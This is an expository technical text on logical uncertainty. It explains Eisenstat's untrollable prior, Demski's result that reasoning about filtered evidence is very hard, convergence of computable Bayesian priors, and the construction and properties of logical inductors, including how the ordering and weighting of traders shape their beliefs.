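A sentence's probability can stay within bounds without converging, so convergence needs its own argument. Suppose the proofs never prove or disprove a sentence x, and we let its probability vary by some tolerance, say 0.01. If mu(x) is 0.01, we can pick a finite set of sentences that includes x and has total probability at least 0.9999 under mu. If we keep drawing from mu, the chance of drawing x before anything outside the set is at least 0.01/0.0101, or about 99%. When x is drawn, the process accepts it, or rejects it because earlier draws have already made it false. So with probability about 99%, the process decides x using only sentences in the finite set.

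A finite set has only finitely many combinations of truth values, and each theorem the agent sees can only rule some of them out. So after some stage N, no further theorem rules out any more. As long as the draws stay inside the set, the process then runs the same way at every later stage. The agent's probabilities for x at any two stages after N therefore differ by at most about 0.01. The same argument works for any tolerance, so the probabilities converge.

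The argument also shows why the limit depends on mu and on which sentences the agent ever sees proved, but not on the order of the proofs. If two agents with the same mu eventually see the same theorems in different orders, each reaches a stage after which new theorems rule out no more combinations. The same combinations then remain for both agents, so their limits are the same. If the theorems include all those of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent, even though the agent started with no knowledge of arithmetic.

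Eisenstat's prior guarantees that the swings die out, but no program can compute stage N for every sentence and every tolerance. Such a program, combined with one that lists the theorems, would compute the limit. The limit would then be a computable coherent prior, which cannot exist.

### What mu fixes for good

The limiting probabilities of independent sentences depend on mu, since no proof settles those sentences. As an extreme example, suppose one agent's mu gives 0.3 to the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and another agent's mu gives 0.75 to its negation. The first agent's belief that Peano arithmetic is consistent can never go above 0.7, and the second's can never fall below 0.75. The two agents would still disagree after studying every theorem of Peano arithmetic.

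Realistic weights would be far smaller, but the limits would still depend on them. Under Eisenstat's prior, as under Demski's older one, a program that never halts always keeps a small probability of halting.

If a sentence has a proof, mu affects the agent's belief in it only until the agent sees the proof, but that effect can be crude. Suppose each extra symbol halves a sentence's weight, as in Demski's older prior. Then "the trillionth digit of pi is even" has twice the weight of its negation, which is one symbol longer. If we ignore all other sentences, the agent initially assigns probability 2/3 to the digit being even, purely because of how the two claims are written.

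Ten sentences each give the digit a different possible value, and propositional logic alone does not rule out several of them being true together. If mu treats each of these sentences and its negation alike, each sentence gets a probability of about one half, rather than the one tenth most people would start with, until the agent sees proofs that the digit has only one value.

The bounds are also weak for nearly all sentences. The weights in mu sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and only finitely many can reach any other positive threshold. If weights halve with each symbol, a sentence with 200 symbols, which is short for a claim about a distant digit written in the bare language of arithmetic, has a weight below 10^-59. The bounds then let a troll halve the sentence's odds nearly 200 times from an even start. A designer can protect a chosen list of important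 sentences by giving them large weights, but mathematics has many infinite families of similar claims, such as one for each whole number, and it seems arbitrary to protect only the first few. So for most claims an agent would care about, Eisenstat's result gives a long-run guarantee but does little to protect an early belief state.

Mercier and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they were still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. Eisenstat's prior is a partial answer. It converges, and it learns each theorem it sees along with the theorem's propositional consequences, but it doesn't learn patterns in the theorems. If a troll shows it a million statements of the form "x implies something", it still assigns probabilities to the next proof as if that proof were a fresh draw from mu. Logical inductors also converge and do learn such patterns, though not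 by conditioning.

### Evidence that someone has selected

A more ambitious agent would try to infer how the proofs are chosen. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) argues that the inference can be extremely hard to compute, even when the selection rule is so simple that the agent can predict each statement before it arrives.

A speaker makes a series of statements to a Bayesian listener. Demski mainly assumes that the listener has a rich hypothesis space, meaning that for every set of statements a program could list, it gives nonzero probability to the speaker listing that set. If the listener also takes whatever the speaker says to be true, and its probabilities for a sentence and its negation never sum to more than 1, then no program can compute its beliefs about the sentences. The condition on negations is very weak, as it does not require the listener to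 know any theorems.

To see why, suppose the speaker lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a fixed order. The listener initially gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is doing this. Each statement that fits the hypothesis raises its probability, which approaches 1. Once it passes 0.9, the listener is at least 90% sure that the speaker will eventually state each theorem, and so at least 90% sure that each theorem is true. Every refutable sentence then has a probability of 0.1 or less. A program that could compute these beliefs could also separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

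The speaker's next sentence is easy to compute here, but how much the listener should believe a particular sentence now is hard to work out. That depends on whether the speaker will ever say it, which no finite amount of listening is sure to reveal.

The listener has to give up one of the assumptions, and Eisenstat's prior does without the rich hypothesis space. Its random process eventually accepts every sentence or its negation, even when the sentence is independent. The prior therefore assigns probability zero to a source that lists only the theorems of Peano arithmetic, although a sound proof search does exactly that. It converges partly because it assigns probability one to a false account of where its evidence comes from, which no evidence can change. This seems acceptable in a proof that untrollable priors exist, but strange in an agent that has to act on its beliefs.

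A 2023 reply to Demski, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, is an attempt to show the same difficulty in everyday life. The post describes a reader who follows two rival camps of news sources of unknown reliability. Believing either camp makes its sources look trustworthy and the other's look unreliable. One commenter complained that the post gives no formal model or proof. Another pointed out that the reader can often check a story by reading the court ruling or scientific paper directly. Similarly, an agent that can run its own computations can check any particular digit of pi if it has enough computing resources.

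### Where computable Bayesians do converge

Outside mathematics, convergence is one of the main advantages of Bayesian reasoning. A classical theorem by Paul Lévy implies that an agent estimating a quantity from a growing stream of data assigns probability 1 to its estimates converging to the true value.

*Bayesian Orgulity*, by the philosopher Gordon Belot, argues that such theorems count against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality because they show that the agent must be certain of its own eventual success, which is a kind of arrogance. The theorems also reveal little about the streams on which the agent fails, except that it gives them total probability zero.

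*Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) identifies those streams for agents with computable priors. It uses randomness tests, each of which gives every infinite stream a score, possibly infinite. A program can approximate the score from below, and the score's average under the agent's prior is a finite, computable number. A stream is Schnorr random if no test gives it an infinite score.

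For example, suppose the prior treats the data as tosses of a fair coin, and let the score be the number of heads before the first tail. The expected score is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The all-heads sequence has an infinite score, so it is not random under this prior. After seeing n heads and no tails, an agent with this prior expects a final score of n + 1, so its estimate grows without bound on the all-heads sequence.

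Setting aside some streams that fail an even more basic test, the paper proves that the agent's estimates of all such scores converge to the true values on exactly the Schnorr random streams. So the estimates fail to converge to the true values only on streams with a regularity that a program could detect and to which the agent's prior assigned probability zero.

The paper also analyzes how fast the agent learns. On some random streams, a program can calculate, for any such score and any accuracy, how much data is enough. This can fail if the tests may have a finite average that no program can compute. The paper constructs settings in which, on every stream where learning succeeds for this wider class, the estimates of some quantity converge at no computable rate. The proof encodes the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop.

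*Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses these results to answer sceptics like Belot. It argues that computable priors are a more realistic model of reasoners, and that an agent with such a prior can expect to learn from any stream that is typical by the agent's own standards. This is a good reply for ordinary data. The agent's confidence that it will learn no longer rests only on failure having probability zero, because we can now describe the streams on which it fails.

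The reply doesn't carry over to learning mathematics. Suppose the data stream lists the truth values of all the sentences of arithmetic in some fixed order. If a computable prior gave positive probability to the set of streams that agree with all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, then conditioning on some finite stretch of data would raise that probability above 0.9, and a program could again sort the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So every computable prior gives that set probability zero, and the true stream belongs to it. A program can also list the finite stretches of data that conflict with Peano arithmetic, so the true stream fails even the more basic test. The true stream is therefore untypical for every computable prior, and the guarantee of convergence does not apply to it.

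## How a logical inductor turns traders into beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues found a way for computable beliefs about mathematics to converge, and to pick up patterns among theorems, without conditioning on proofs. They treat each probability as a price and require only that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from the prices while risking a limited amount. Many features of good reasoning follow from that requirement, because some trader could exploit any lasting mistake in the prices.

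### Prices, theorems and traders

In a market for sentences, a share in "The trillionth digit of pi is even" pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who assigns the sentence a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents each.

Time is divided into days, which are stages of computation. Each day the reasoner writes down its belief state, a finite list of sentences with a price between 0 and 1 for each. Every sentence not on the list has price 0. Writing beliefs down separates what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count before saying whether a sum of several dozen ones is even.

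A deductive process is a program that lists theorems over time. On day n it gives a finite set of sentences, D_n, which includes everything it listed earlier. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A sentence stating the parity of the trillionth digit of pi will appear in one of these sets, though possibly after an enormous number of days.

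Until then, the reasoner has to allow for some impossible situations. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if every sentence in D_n is true in it. Early on, there are plausible worlds in which the trillionth digit is both a 3 and a 7, because the theorems that rule this out have not yet appeared. These worlds serve much the same purpose as Hacking's personally possible worlds.

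A trader is a program that buys and sells shares in sentences at the current prices. For each day it produces a finite set of orders. Each order is a formula for the number of shares to buy in some sentence, where a negative number means a sale. The formula can use that day's prices and all earlier ones. For example, a trader might buy (0.6 − price) shares in a sentence, so it buys when the price is below 60 cents and sells when it is above.

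A trader can make money from sentences without any information about their subject matter. For example, it might compare the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A", which is true in exactly the same worlds. If A costs 50 cents and "not not A" costs 56 cents, the trader can buy 0.06 shares of A and sell 0.06 shares of "not not A", making about a third of a cent whether A is true or false.

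### Unlimited gains from limited risk

A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus what its shares would be worth if that world were the real one. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

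A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose A and B are both independent, but "A or B" is a theorem. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

*A sequence of belief states is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.* A trader is efficiently computable if the number of steps it takes to produce its orders for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor over it.

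This requirement is much weaker than the one in the traditional betting argument. A reasoner may lose money on a digit of pi it has not computed, as long as no efficient trader can inflict such losses without limit.

Polynomial time isn't essential. If only traders that run in linear time count, the same method gives a cheaper inductor that misses more patterns.

The ceiling on traders' gains covers gains that are merely possible. A trader exploits the market if its net worth grows without limit in worlds that stay plausible, even if no theorem ever confirms that its shares pay out. Counting these possible gains keeps the prices of independent sentences away from 0 and 1.

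### Listing and budgeting the traders

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built to meet the criterion must guard against infinitely many traders while doing only a finite amount of work each day.

The algorithm begins with an enumeration of traders, a list of all the efficient traders, meaning those that run in polynomial time. No program can decide in general whether other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs, each consisting of a Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a program) and a polynomial that serves as a time limit. On day n, it runs the machine on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the machine finishes in time with valid orders, the trader places them that day. Otherwise, the trader does nothing. Every pair therefore defines an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.

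Trader k starts trading on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. A trader that would have exploited the market by starting on day 1 still exploits it after starting late, because the trades it misses on finitely many days are worth only a finite amount.

A trader with no limit on its losses could do a lot of damage if the algorithm pooled its orders with everyone else's, so a subroutine called Budgeter caps each trader's losses at b dollars. Suppose b is 5 and the trader is already down $3 in one plausible world. If today's orders could lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter cuts all of them in half, because the trader has only $2 left there. It repeats this calculation for every plausible world and applies the most severe cut. If the trader's orders, before any cuts, would already have lost $5 or more on an earlier day in a world plausible at the time, Budgeter permanently stops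 it from trading.

No single cap on losses suits every trader, so the algorithm runs a copy of each one with budget b = 1, another with b = 2, and so on. If a trader exploits the market, its losses never exceed some fixed bound. Any copy with a budget larger than that bound trades exactly as the original does, so it exploits the market too.

A subroutine called TradingFirm adds up all these copies. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b). For example, trader 1 with a budget of $1 has weight 1/4, and trader 10 with a budget of $3 has weight 1/8,192. The most that the whole firm can ever lose, in any plausible world, is the sum of all the budgets times their weights:

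Summing b × 2^(−k−b) over all positive integers k and b gives (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ...) = 1 × 2 = $2.

The firm's worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times the worth of any one copy, minus $2. If some copy's worth can grow without limit, so can the firm's. This means the algorithm only has to defend its prices against the firm.

(The sum over budgets is infinite, but a program can still calculate it. The algorithm can work out a limit on how much the active traders could have lost so far. Budgeter leaves a trader's orders alone for every budget above that limit, so the rest of the sum has a simple closed form.)

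### Finding prices that leave nothing to gain

Prices and trades depend on each other. A third subroutine, MarketMaker, handles this by looking for prices at which the firm has almost nothing to gain. Suppose a price is adjusted by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at that price, then replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. MarketMaker looks for a price that this adjustment leaves unchanged.

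The trader who buys (0.6 − price) shares makes a simple example:

| Price tried | Shares the trader buys | Price after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | −0.30 (a sale) | 0.60 |

The only price that stays put is 0.6, so the market's probability for the sentence is 0.6, and the trader neither buys nor sells.

Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but it gives the right result at prices of 0 and 1. If the trader buys and the price doesn't change, the price must be 1, because buying would have raised any lower price. The trader can't profit from a share bought for $1. If the trader sells and the price doesn't change, the price must be 0, and the trader can't profit by selling shares for $0.

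Repeating the adjustment does not always find such a price. A more aggressive trader who buys 3 × (0.6 − price) shares also leaves the price unchanged only at 0.6. But if we start at 0.5, the adjustment moves the price to 0.8, then 0.2, and then back and forth between 1 and 0 forever. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a suitable price exists, because it says that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it is. With a hundred sentences, the cube has a hundred dimensions and each point in it is a full list of prices.

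Brouwer's theorem needs continuity, so a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. Suppose a trader deals in a sentence that amounts to "My price today is below 50 cents", buying one share when the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. Its orders would push every price below 50 cents up to $1 and every other price down to $0, so no price would be stable. If its orders varied continuously, they would have to reach zero at some price as it switched from buying to selling, and the price could settle there.

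The exact fixed point may include irrational prices, so MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices one by one and stops at the first where the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. It can check this because the trades involve finitely many sentences, and so finitely many combinations of truth values. Some rational list near the fixed point must pass, because the firm's gains vary continuously with the prices. The list where MarketMaker stops is the belief state for day n.

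The algorithm works because the firm's gains are bounded. In any world, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... dollars over all days, which totals $1. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, and its gains would be unbounded. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

The protection these numbers give can be loose. If the firm's worth stays at or below $1, a copy with weight 2^(−k−b) can be worth at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is $24,576 for trader 10 with a budget of $3. The limit doubles with each later place on the list, so listing the traders in a different order can give different beliefs on any particular day.

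Theorems enter the algorithm only through the budgets. MarketMaker guards against gains in every world, including those that contradict theorems. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has bought three shares in a sentence at 30 cents each. In the worst plausible world it has 10 cents left to risk. When the deductive process lists the sentence, the worlds in which it is false are no longer plausible, and the trader has 1 − 0.90 + 3 = $3.10 to risk in every remaining world. Another trader with the same budget, who sold one share at 30 cents, has only 30 cents left. Traders who were right gain influence over the next day's prices at the expense of those who were wrong.

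### What holds for every logical inductor

The following results hold for anything that meets the criterion, not just this algorithm. Their proofs each describe an efficient trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved.

Prices in a logical inductor converge, because a trader could exploit a price that kept oscillating. Suppose the price of some sentence goes below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can start buying when the price falls below 45 cents, so that it owns one full share by the time the price reaches 40, and start selling when the price passes 55 cents, so that it has sold the share by 60. Each round earns at least 10 cents. The trader never owns more than one share, so it never has more than 45 cents at risk, and its profits grow without limit. A trader who bought ten shares in the first round, a hundred in the next and a thousand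 after that would also profit from every round, but its possible losses would be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market. Because prices converge, the troll cannot push a logical inductor's beliefs up and down forever, as it could with a conditioning agent's.

The limiting prices are coherent, because a trader could exploit them if they weren't. If the price of some theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process had listed the theorem and the price was staying below 95 cents, then buy a share every day and gain at least 5 cents on each. Similarly, if A and B can't both be true, but their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "A or B" settles at 60, a trader can wait for the theorem ruling out both to appear. Each day it can then buy a share in "A or B" for 60 cents and sell one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents. The payoffs cancel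 out in every plausible world, leaving a profit of about 10 cents a day.

These traders must start on the right day. It may be impossible to work out which day that is, but the proof only requires that an efficient trader with that day built in exists, and one exists for every possible starting day.

According to *Market Logic I*, this method approximates classical probability only because classical logic is built into it. The published version of the method builds it in by letting traders bet on every combination of sentences with "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft instead used special exchange rules, such as letting a trader exchange shares of a sentence and of its negation for cash.

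Demski's older prior is also coherent in the limit. The more distinctive result, provability induction, concerns timing. If an efficient program can write down a series of theorems one by one, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however hard the theorems are to prove.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general. Running the program on input n still gives a proof of the single instance "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are easy to write down, so for all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth one a probability near 1 by day n, even if the deductive process won't finish the calculation until much later.

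The proof uses a trader that buys a share in the nth sentence on day n if it costs less than, say, 90 cents. The trader then waits for the deductive process to list that sentence before buying again, so it never has more than one share outstanding, and it earns at least 10 cents on each share. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited money.

A logical inductor can take a very long time to start believing provable sentences on time, meaning by day n for the nth sentence. Suppose the deductive process proves the nth sentence on day 10^(n−1), so it proves the first on day 1, the second on day 10, and the third on day 100. A trader who buys the second sentence on day 2 gets paid on day 10, and can then buy the tenth sentence, which pays out on day one billion. The share it buys that day pays out on day 10^999,999,999. After these three trades it may have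 made only 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader would do better, but the theorem guarantees timely belief only for all large enough n, and sets no limit on how long the inductor may take to get there.

For any logical inductor, no program can compute how long the price of each theorem will take to approach 1. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every tolerance, a day after which the price stays within that tolerance of 1. Then, for any sentence, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price after the computed day that falls outside the tolerance. If the sentence is a theorem, we would find the proof. If not, its limiting price is below 1, and we would eventually find a price outside some tolerance. This would sort theorems from all other sentences, which no program can do.

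Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. If an efficient program can list groups of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each group is true, then for large n, the prices in the nth group add up to nearly 1 on day n. Unlike Eisenstat's prior, a logical inductor therefore learns to give a new digit's ten possible values probabilities that add up to about 1 before any proof about that digit appears.

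A logical inductor learns frequencies when it can find no better pattern. Let the nth sentence say that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that calculating the digit is infeasible. Assume that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these sentences in which the fraction that are true differs from a tenth. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept dropping below 9 cents, a trader could buy at those moments, and about one share in ten would pay $1, for an average profit of more than a cent per share. Likewise, the price of a sentence saying that such a digit is even approaches 50 cents. A logical inductor can therefore treat a logical coin, an uncomputed logical fact used in place of a coin toss, much as anyone would treat a real coin, at least when it comes late in a long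 series of similar coins.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using such prices to predict other agents. Two programs that can read each other's code may each have to choose whether to cooperate or defect. One design cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it has no estimate of what the other will do until the search succeeds. A logical inductor would put a price on "the other program cooperates" while the search was still running. This helps an agent that meets many similar opponents. With a single unfamiliar opponent, the criterion doesn't ensure that the price is accurate before the search finds a proof.

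### Beliefs that move without a Bayesian update

A conditioning agent changes its beliefs only when it learns a sentence, and its old beliefs and that sentence determine its new ones. In the logical induction algorithm, by contrast, prices can change even on a day when the deductive process lists nothing new, because another trader has joined or an existing one has had time for a longer calculation. When a theorem does appear, the traders who bet on it have more money to bet on other sentences, including ones with no logical connection to it. This resembles a Bayesian giving more weight to hypotheses that predicted well, but yesterday's prices and today's theorem are not enough to determine today's prices.

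In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the way their inductor updates is "not very transparent", and they leave room for a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

In a talk, Demski said that logical induction leads to more or less the same insight as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism. On Jeffrey's view, conditioning is only one legitimate way of learning, and a reasoner may change its mind without becoming certain of any new proposition. For example, a mathematician may reasonably grow more confident in a conjecture after thinking about it for an afternoon, without proving anything.

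An agent that updates by conditioning never expects its beliefs to move in a particular direction, and logical inductors come to have a similar property. For any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, consider the nth sentence's price on day n and the price the inductor expects, on day n, that the sentence will have on some chosen later day. The gap between the two shrinks to zero as n grows. If the inductor expected a higher price later, traders would buy now and sell then.

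The probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Conditioning all of a logical inductor's belief states on B gives a logical inductor over the theory with B added as an axiom. Early on, though, the ratio can exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences and that, on day 17, prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. The ratio is 12, so their definition caps the probability at 1.

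Logical inductors also don't guarantee that probabilities conditional on a false mathematical claim make sense. This matters for an agent that knows its own program, because its action is then a logical fact. When it asks what would happen if it took an action it won't take, it is conditioning on a false mathematical claim.

### Ruined days, running time and attention

A logical inductor can have nonsensical beliefs on any finite number of days and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices on day 23 to zero. We could also replace its first million belief states with any others a program can compute, since no trader can make unlimited money in a million days. So knowing only that an agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor tells us nothing about its beliefs on day 23. If an agent chooses its policy early, the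 beliefs behind that choice depend on the details of its particular algorithm.

The known algorithm is too slow to use, with a running time that Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal". MarketMaker finds prices by brute force. For just ten sentences priced in whole cents, there are more than 10^20 possible price lists, and each may need checking against 1,024 combinations of truth values. Every day, the number of sentences can grow as new traders join, and the required accuracy doubles. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run but that resembles useful techniques for combining the advice of many experts. They suggest that a market of very simple traders, with approximate prices for a narrow set of questions, might work in practice, but they did not test this.

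An agent also can't direct the algorithm at a particular question. Even if the agent only needs to know the parity of the trillionth digit of pi, the algorithm runs through its list of traders and takes in whatever theorems the deductive process lists, whether or not they bear on the decision. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate about a separate program that would direct the computing, consult a partly trained inductor about which facts are likely to be related, and sometimes decide that further training is the best use of its time. Such a program would also need a way to decide when to stop training and act on the prices it has.

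## What the order and weight of traders decide

The logical induction criterion lets designers list traders in any order and, within limits, give them any weights. Two designers could use the same theory, deductive process and code, and still build agents that disagree because they enumerate traders differently. The disagreement has to die out on some questions, but it can last forever on others, and there a designer can even choose roughly where an agent's beliefs will end up.

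### Two traders in two orders

Suppose that only two traders ever place orders in the known algorithm, both for the same independent sentence. Each day the high bidder buys (0.6 − price) shares and the low bidder buys (0.2 − price) shares. The copies of the trader in place k have a combined weight of 2^(−k), so place 1 carries a weight of 1/2 and place 2 a weight of 1/4. Both traders are active by day 2. If the high bidder has place 1, the firm's orders cancel when

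1/2 × (0.6 − price) + 1/4 × (0.2 − price) = 0,

which gives a price of about 0.47. If the traders swap places, the price is about 0.33.

These are the exact clearing prices, but MarketMaker stops at the first price it tries where the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. On day 2 that limit is 25 cents, and with the high bidder in place 1, any price between about 10 and 85 cents is acceptable. So for the first few days, the order in which MarketMaker tries prices matters at least as much as the order of traders. By day 20 the limit is about a millionth of a dollar, and the traders determine the price almost exactly.

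The order can also decide where the price ends up. At 47 cents, the low bidder sells 0.27 shares a day and would lose 14 cents a day if the sentence were true, while the high bidder would lose only 6 cents a day if it were false. No proof ever settles the sentence, so Budgeter has to allow for both losses. After seven days of trading, the low bidder's $1 copy has almost nothing left to bet, and the price rises to 52 cents. As its larger copies run out in turn, the price creeps up towards 60 cents. If the low bidder is in place 1 instead, each trader stands to lose about 9 cents a day, so they run out of money at the same rate and the price stays at 33 cents, though a small push would send it towards 60 or 20 cents.

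Moving a trader from place 1 to place 20 divides its weight by 2^19, or 524,288. The trader can't make up for this with bigger orders, because Budgeter limits the total its copies can lose of the firm's money to $1 in place 1 and about two millionths of a dollar in place 20. It can catch up only by winning bets. A trader that staked everything at 50 cents would double its money with each win, so it would need 19 wins in a row, and it might have to wait for a proof each time.

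Halving the weight at each place is a choice. The proof that no trader can exploit the market requires only that the budgets, multiplied by their weights, have a finite sum. A designer could instead give place k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), as Hutter and colleagues did for their list of models. The trader in place 20 would then have 1/210 of the weight of the trader in place 1. The prices in the two-trader example would change to 50 cents with the high bidder first and 30 cents with the low bidder first.

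### What every order agrees on

In every logical inductor, the price of a provable sentence converges to 1 and the price of a refutable sentence to 0. Any two enumerations of traders therefore lead to the same final belief about the trillionth digit of pi.

They also lead to the same beliefs about many patterns. Suppose that a program never halts on any input, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the program halts on input n within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows. A finite run of the program would refute each of these sentences, and a trader can write the sentence down without calculating f(n). Similarly, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1.

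So all logical inductors eventually stop expecting such a program to halt within any particular time limit. They can still disagree forever about whether it ever halts, because that claim is independent. If an agent's payoffs depend only on computations that finish, such as the moves that other agents' programs make before a deadline, this permanent disagreement matters much less than temporary disagreements.

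### How long a bad place can hurt

Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain beliefs over any finite stretch of days. Suppose some trader exploits the altered market. Its later orders may depend on the altered prices, but each day's belief state is a finite list, so another trader can store the altered lists and place the same later orders in the original market. The two traders' gains differ only by their trades on finitely many days, so the second trader exploits the original market, which is impossible because the original is a logical inductor.

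Unlike the criterion, the known algorithm guarantees something about particular days, but the guarantee depends on the enumeration of traders. Suppose a trader waits until the deductive process has listed a certain theorem, then buys one share of it on every day when the price is below 90 cents, gaining at least 10 cents per share. If the trader is first in the enumeration, its $1 copy can never be worth more than $12, so the price can be below 90 cents on at most 120 days after the theorem appears. If it is 20th, the same copy can be worth up to $6.3 million, which allows about 63 million such days. Other traders will usually correct the price sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

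A better order of traders can speed up convergence for a chosen list of theorems. No order gives a computable bound on the convergence time of every theorem, because we could use such a bound to decide which sentences are theorems. That would solve the halting problem, since if the theory proves only truths, "this program halts" is a theorem exactly when the program halts.

The limit on traders' running time also affects how fast the inductor learns. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if we consult a polynomial-time inductor only on certain later days, spaced ever further apart, its beliefs meet the criterion against exponential-time traders. A designer who allows only fast traders therefore gets an inductor that learns more slowly but can still match the stronger one later.

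### Sentences that no proof settles

For independent sentences, the enumeration can affect the limiting price as well as how prices approach it. The criterion still requires a sentence's limiting price to be above 0 if the theory does not refute it, and below 1 if the theory does not prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

A trader with $1 can keep the price from going to 0 by buying one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1. If the price went to 0, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in a world that always stays plausible. A trader that sells as the price approaches $1 keeps it from going to $1 in the same way.

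The enumeration determines how far above 0 the price has to stay. Suppose a trader will buy up to 14 shares of a sentence while the price is below 7 cents, spending at most 98 cents. If the theory never refutes the sentence, all 14 shares would earn the trader a profit of more than $13 in some plausible world. Since a $1 copy in place 1 can't be worth more than $12, the trader never gets all its shares, and the price can't settle below 7 cents. For a copy in place 20, the same argument guarantees only that the price can't settle below about one part in 6.3 million. A trader's place thus has a similar effect to mu in Eisenstat's prior, which also set a minimum probability for each unsettled sentence.

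Non-dogmatism for single sentences doesn't guarantee that a whole theory gets positive probability, because a theory can have infinitely many axioms. ZFC, the standard set theory, does. If an inductor gave each axiom a limiting probability of one half, independently of the others, the probability that the first n are all true would be 2^(−n), which goes to 0 as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger result, uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can list a set of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, then one positive number is a lower bound on all their limiting prices. This applies to the sentences "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true" for each n. If ZFC is consistent with the inductor's theory, the inductor gives a positive limiting probability to all the axioms being true together.

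The proof combines many traders into one. For each number k, one trader spends at most $1 buying up to k + 1 shares in the listed sentences when their prices are below 1/(k + 1). If the prices had no common lower bound, every trader would get all its shares, and the trader for k would be worth at least k dollars in a world where all the sentences are true. The combined trader gives weight 1/2 to the trader that can reach $2, 1/4 to one that can reach $8, 1/8 to one that can reach $24, and so on. It can lose at most $1, but its parts can contribute $1, $2, $3, and so on, so its possible gains have no limit.

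A further result, the Occam bound, favours simple sentences. Let the complexity of a sentence be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some positive constant C, every sentence that the theory does not refute has a limiting price of at least

C × 2^(−complexity),

and every sentence that the theory does not prove has a limiting price of at most 1 minus that amount. The same C works for all sentences. If the shortest program for a sentence has 100 bits, its price settles at or above C × 8 × 10^(−31).

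How useful the bound is to a designer depends mostly on the constant C. C depends on the programming language used to measure complexity and, in the known algorithm, on the place of the trader that enforces the bound. This trader spends at most $1 in total on sentences priced too low for their complexity. Each later place doubles the most the trader can be worth and so halves the C that the proof guarantees. If the trader is in place 1,000, the guaranteed C is below 10^(−300). The bound does constrain the limit, but for most sentences it allows almost any probability.

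### Choosing where the price ends up

For any coherent probability distribution, any finite list of sentences and any tolerance, a designer can choose a logical inductor over the same theory whose limiting prices for the listed sentences are all within that tolerance of the distribution. In other words, the set of limits is dense in the coherent distributions under pointwise convergence.

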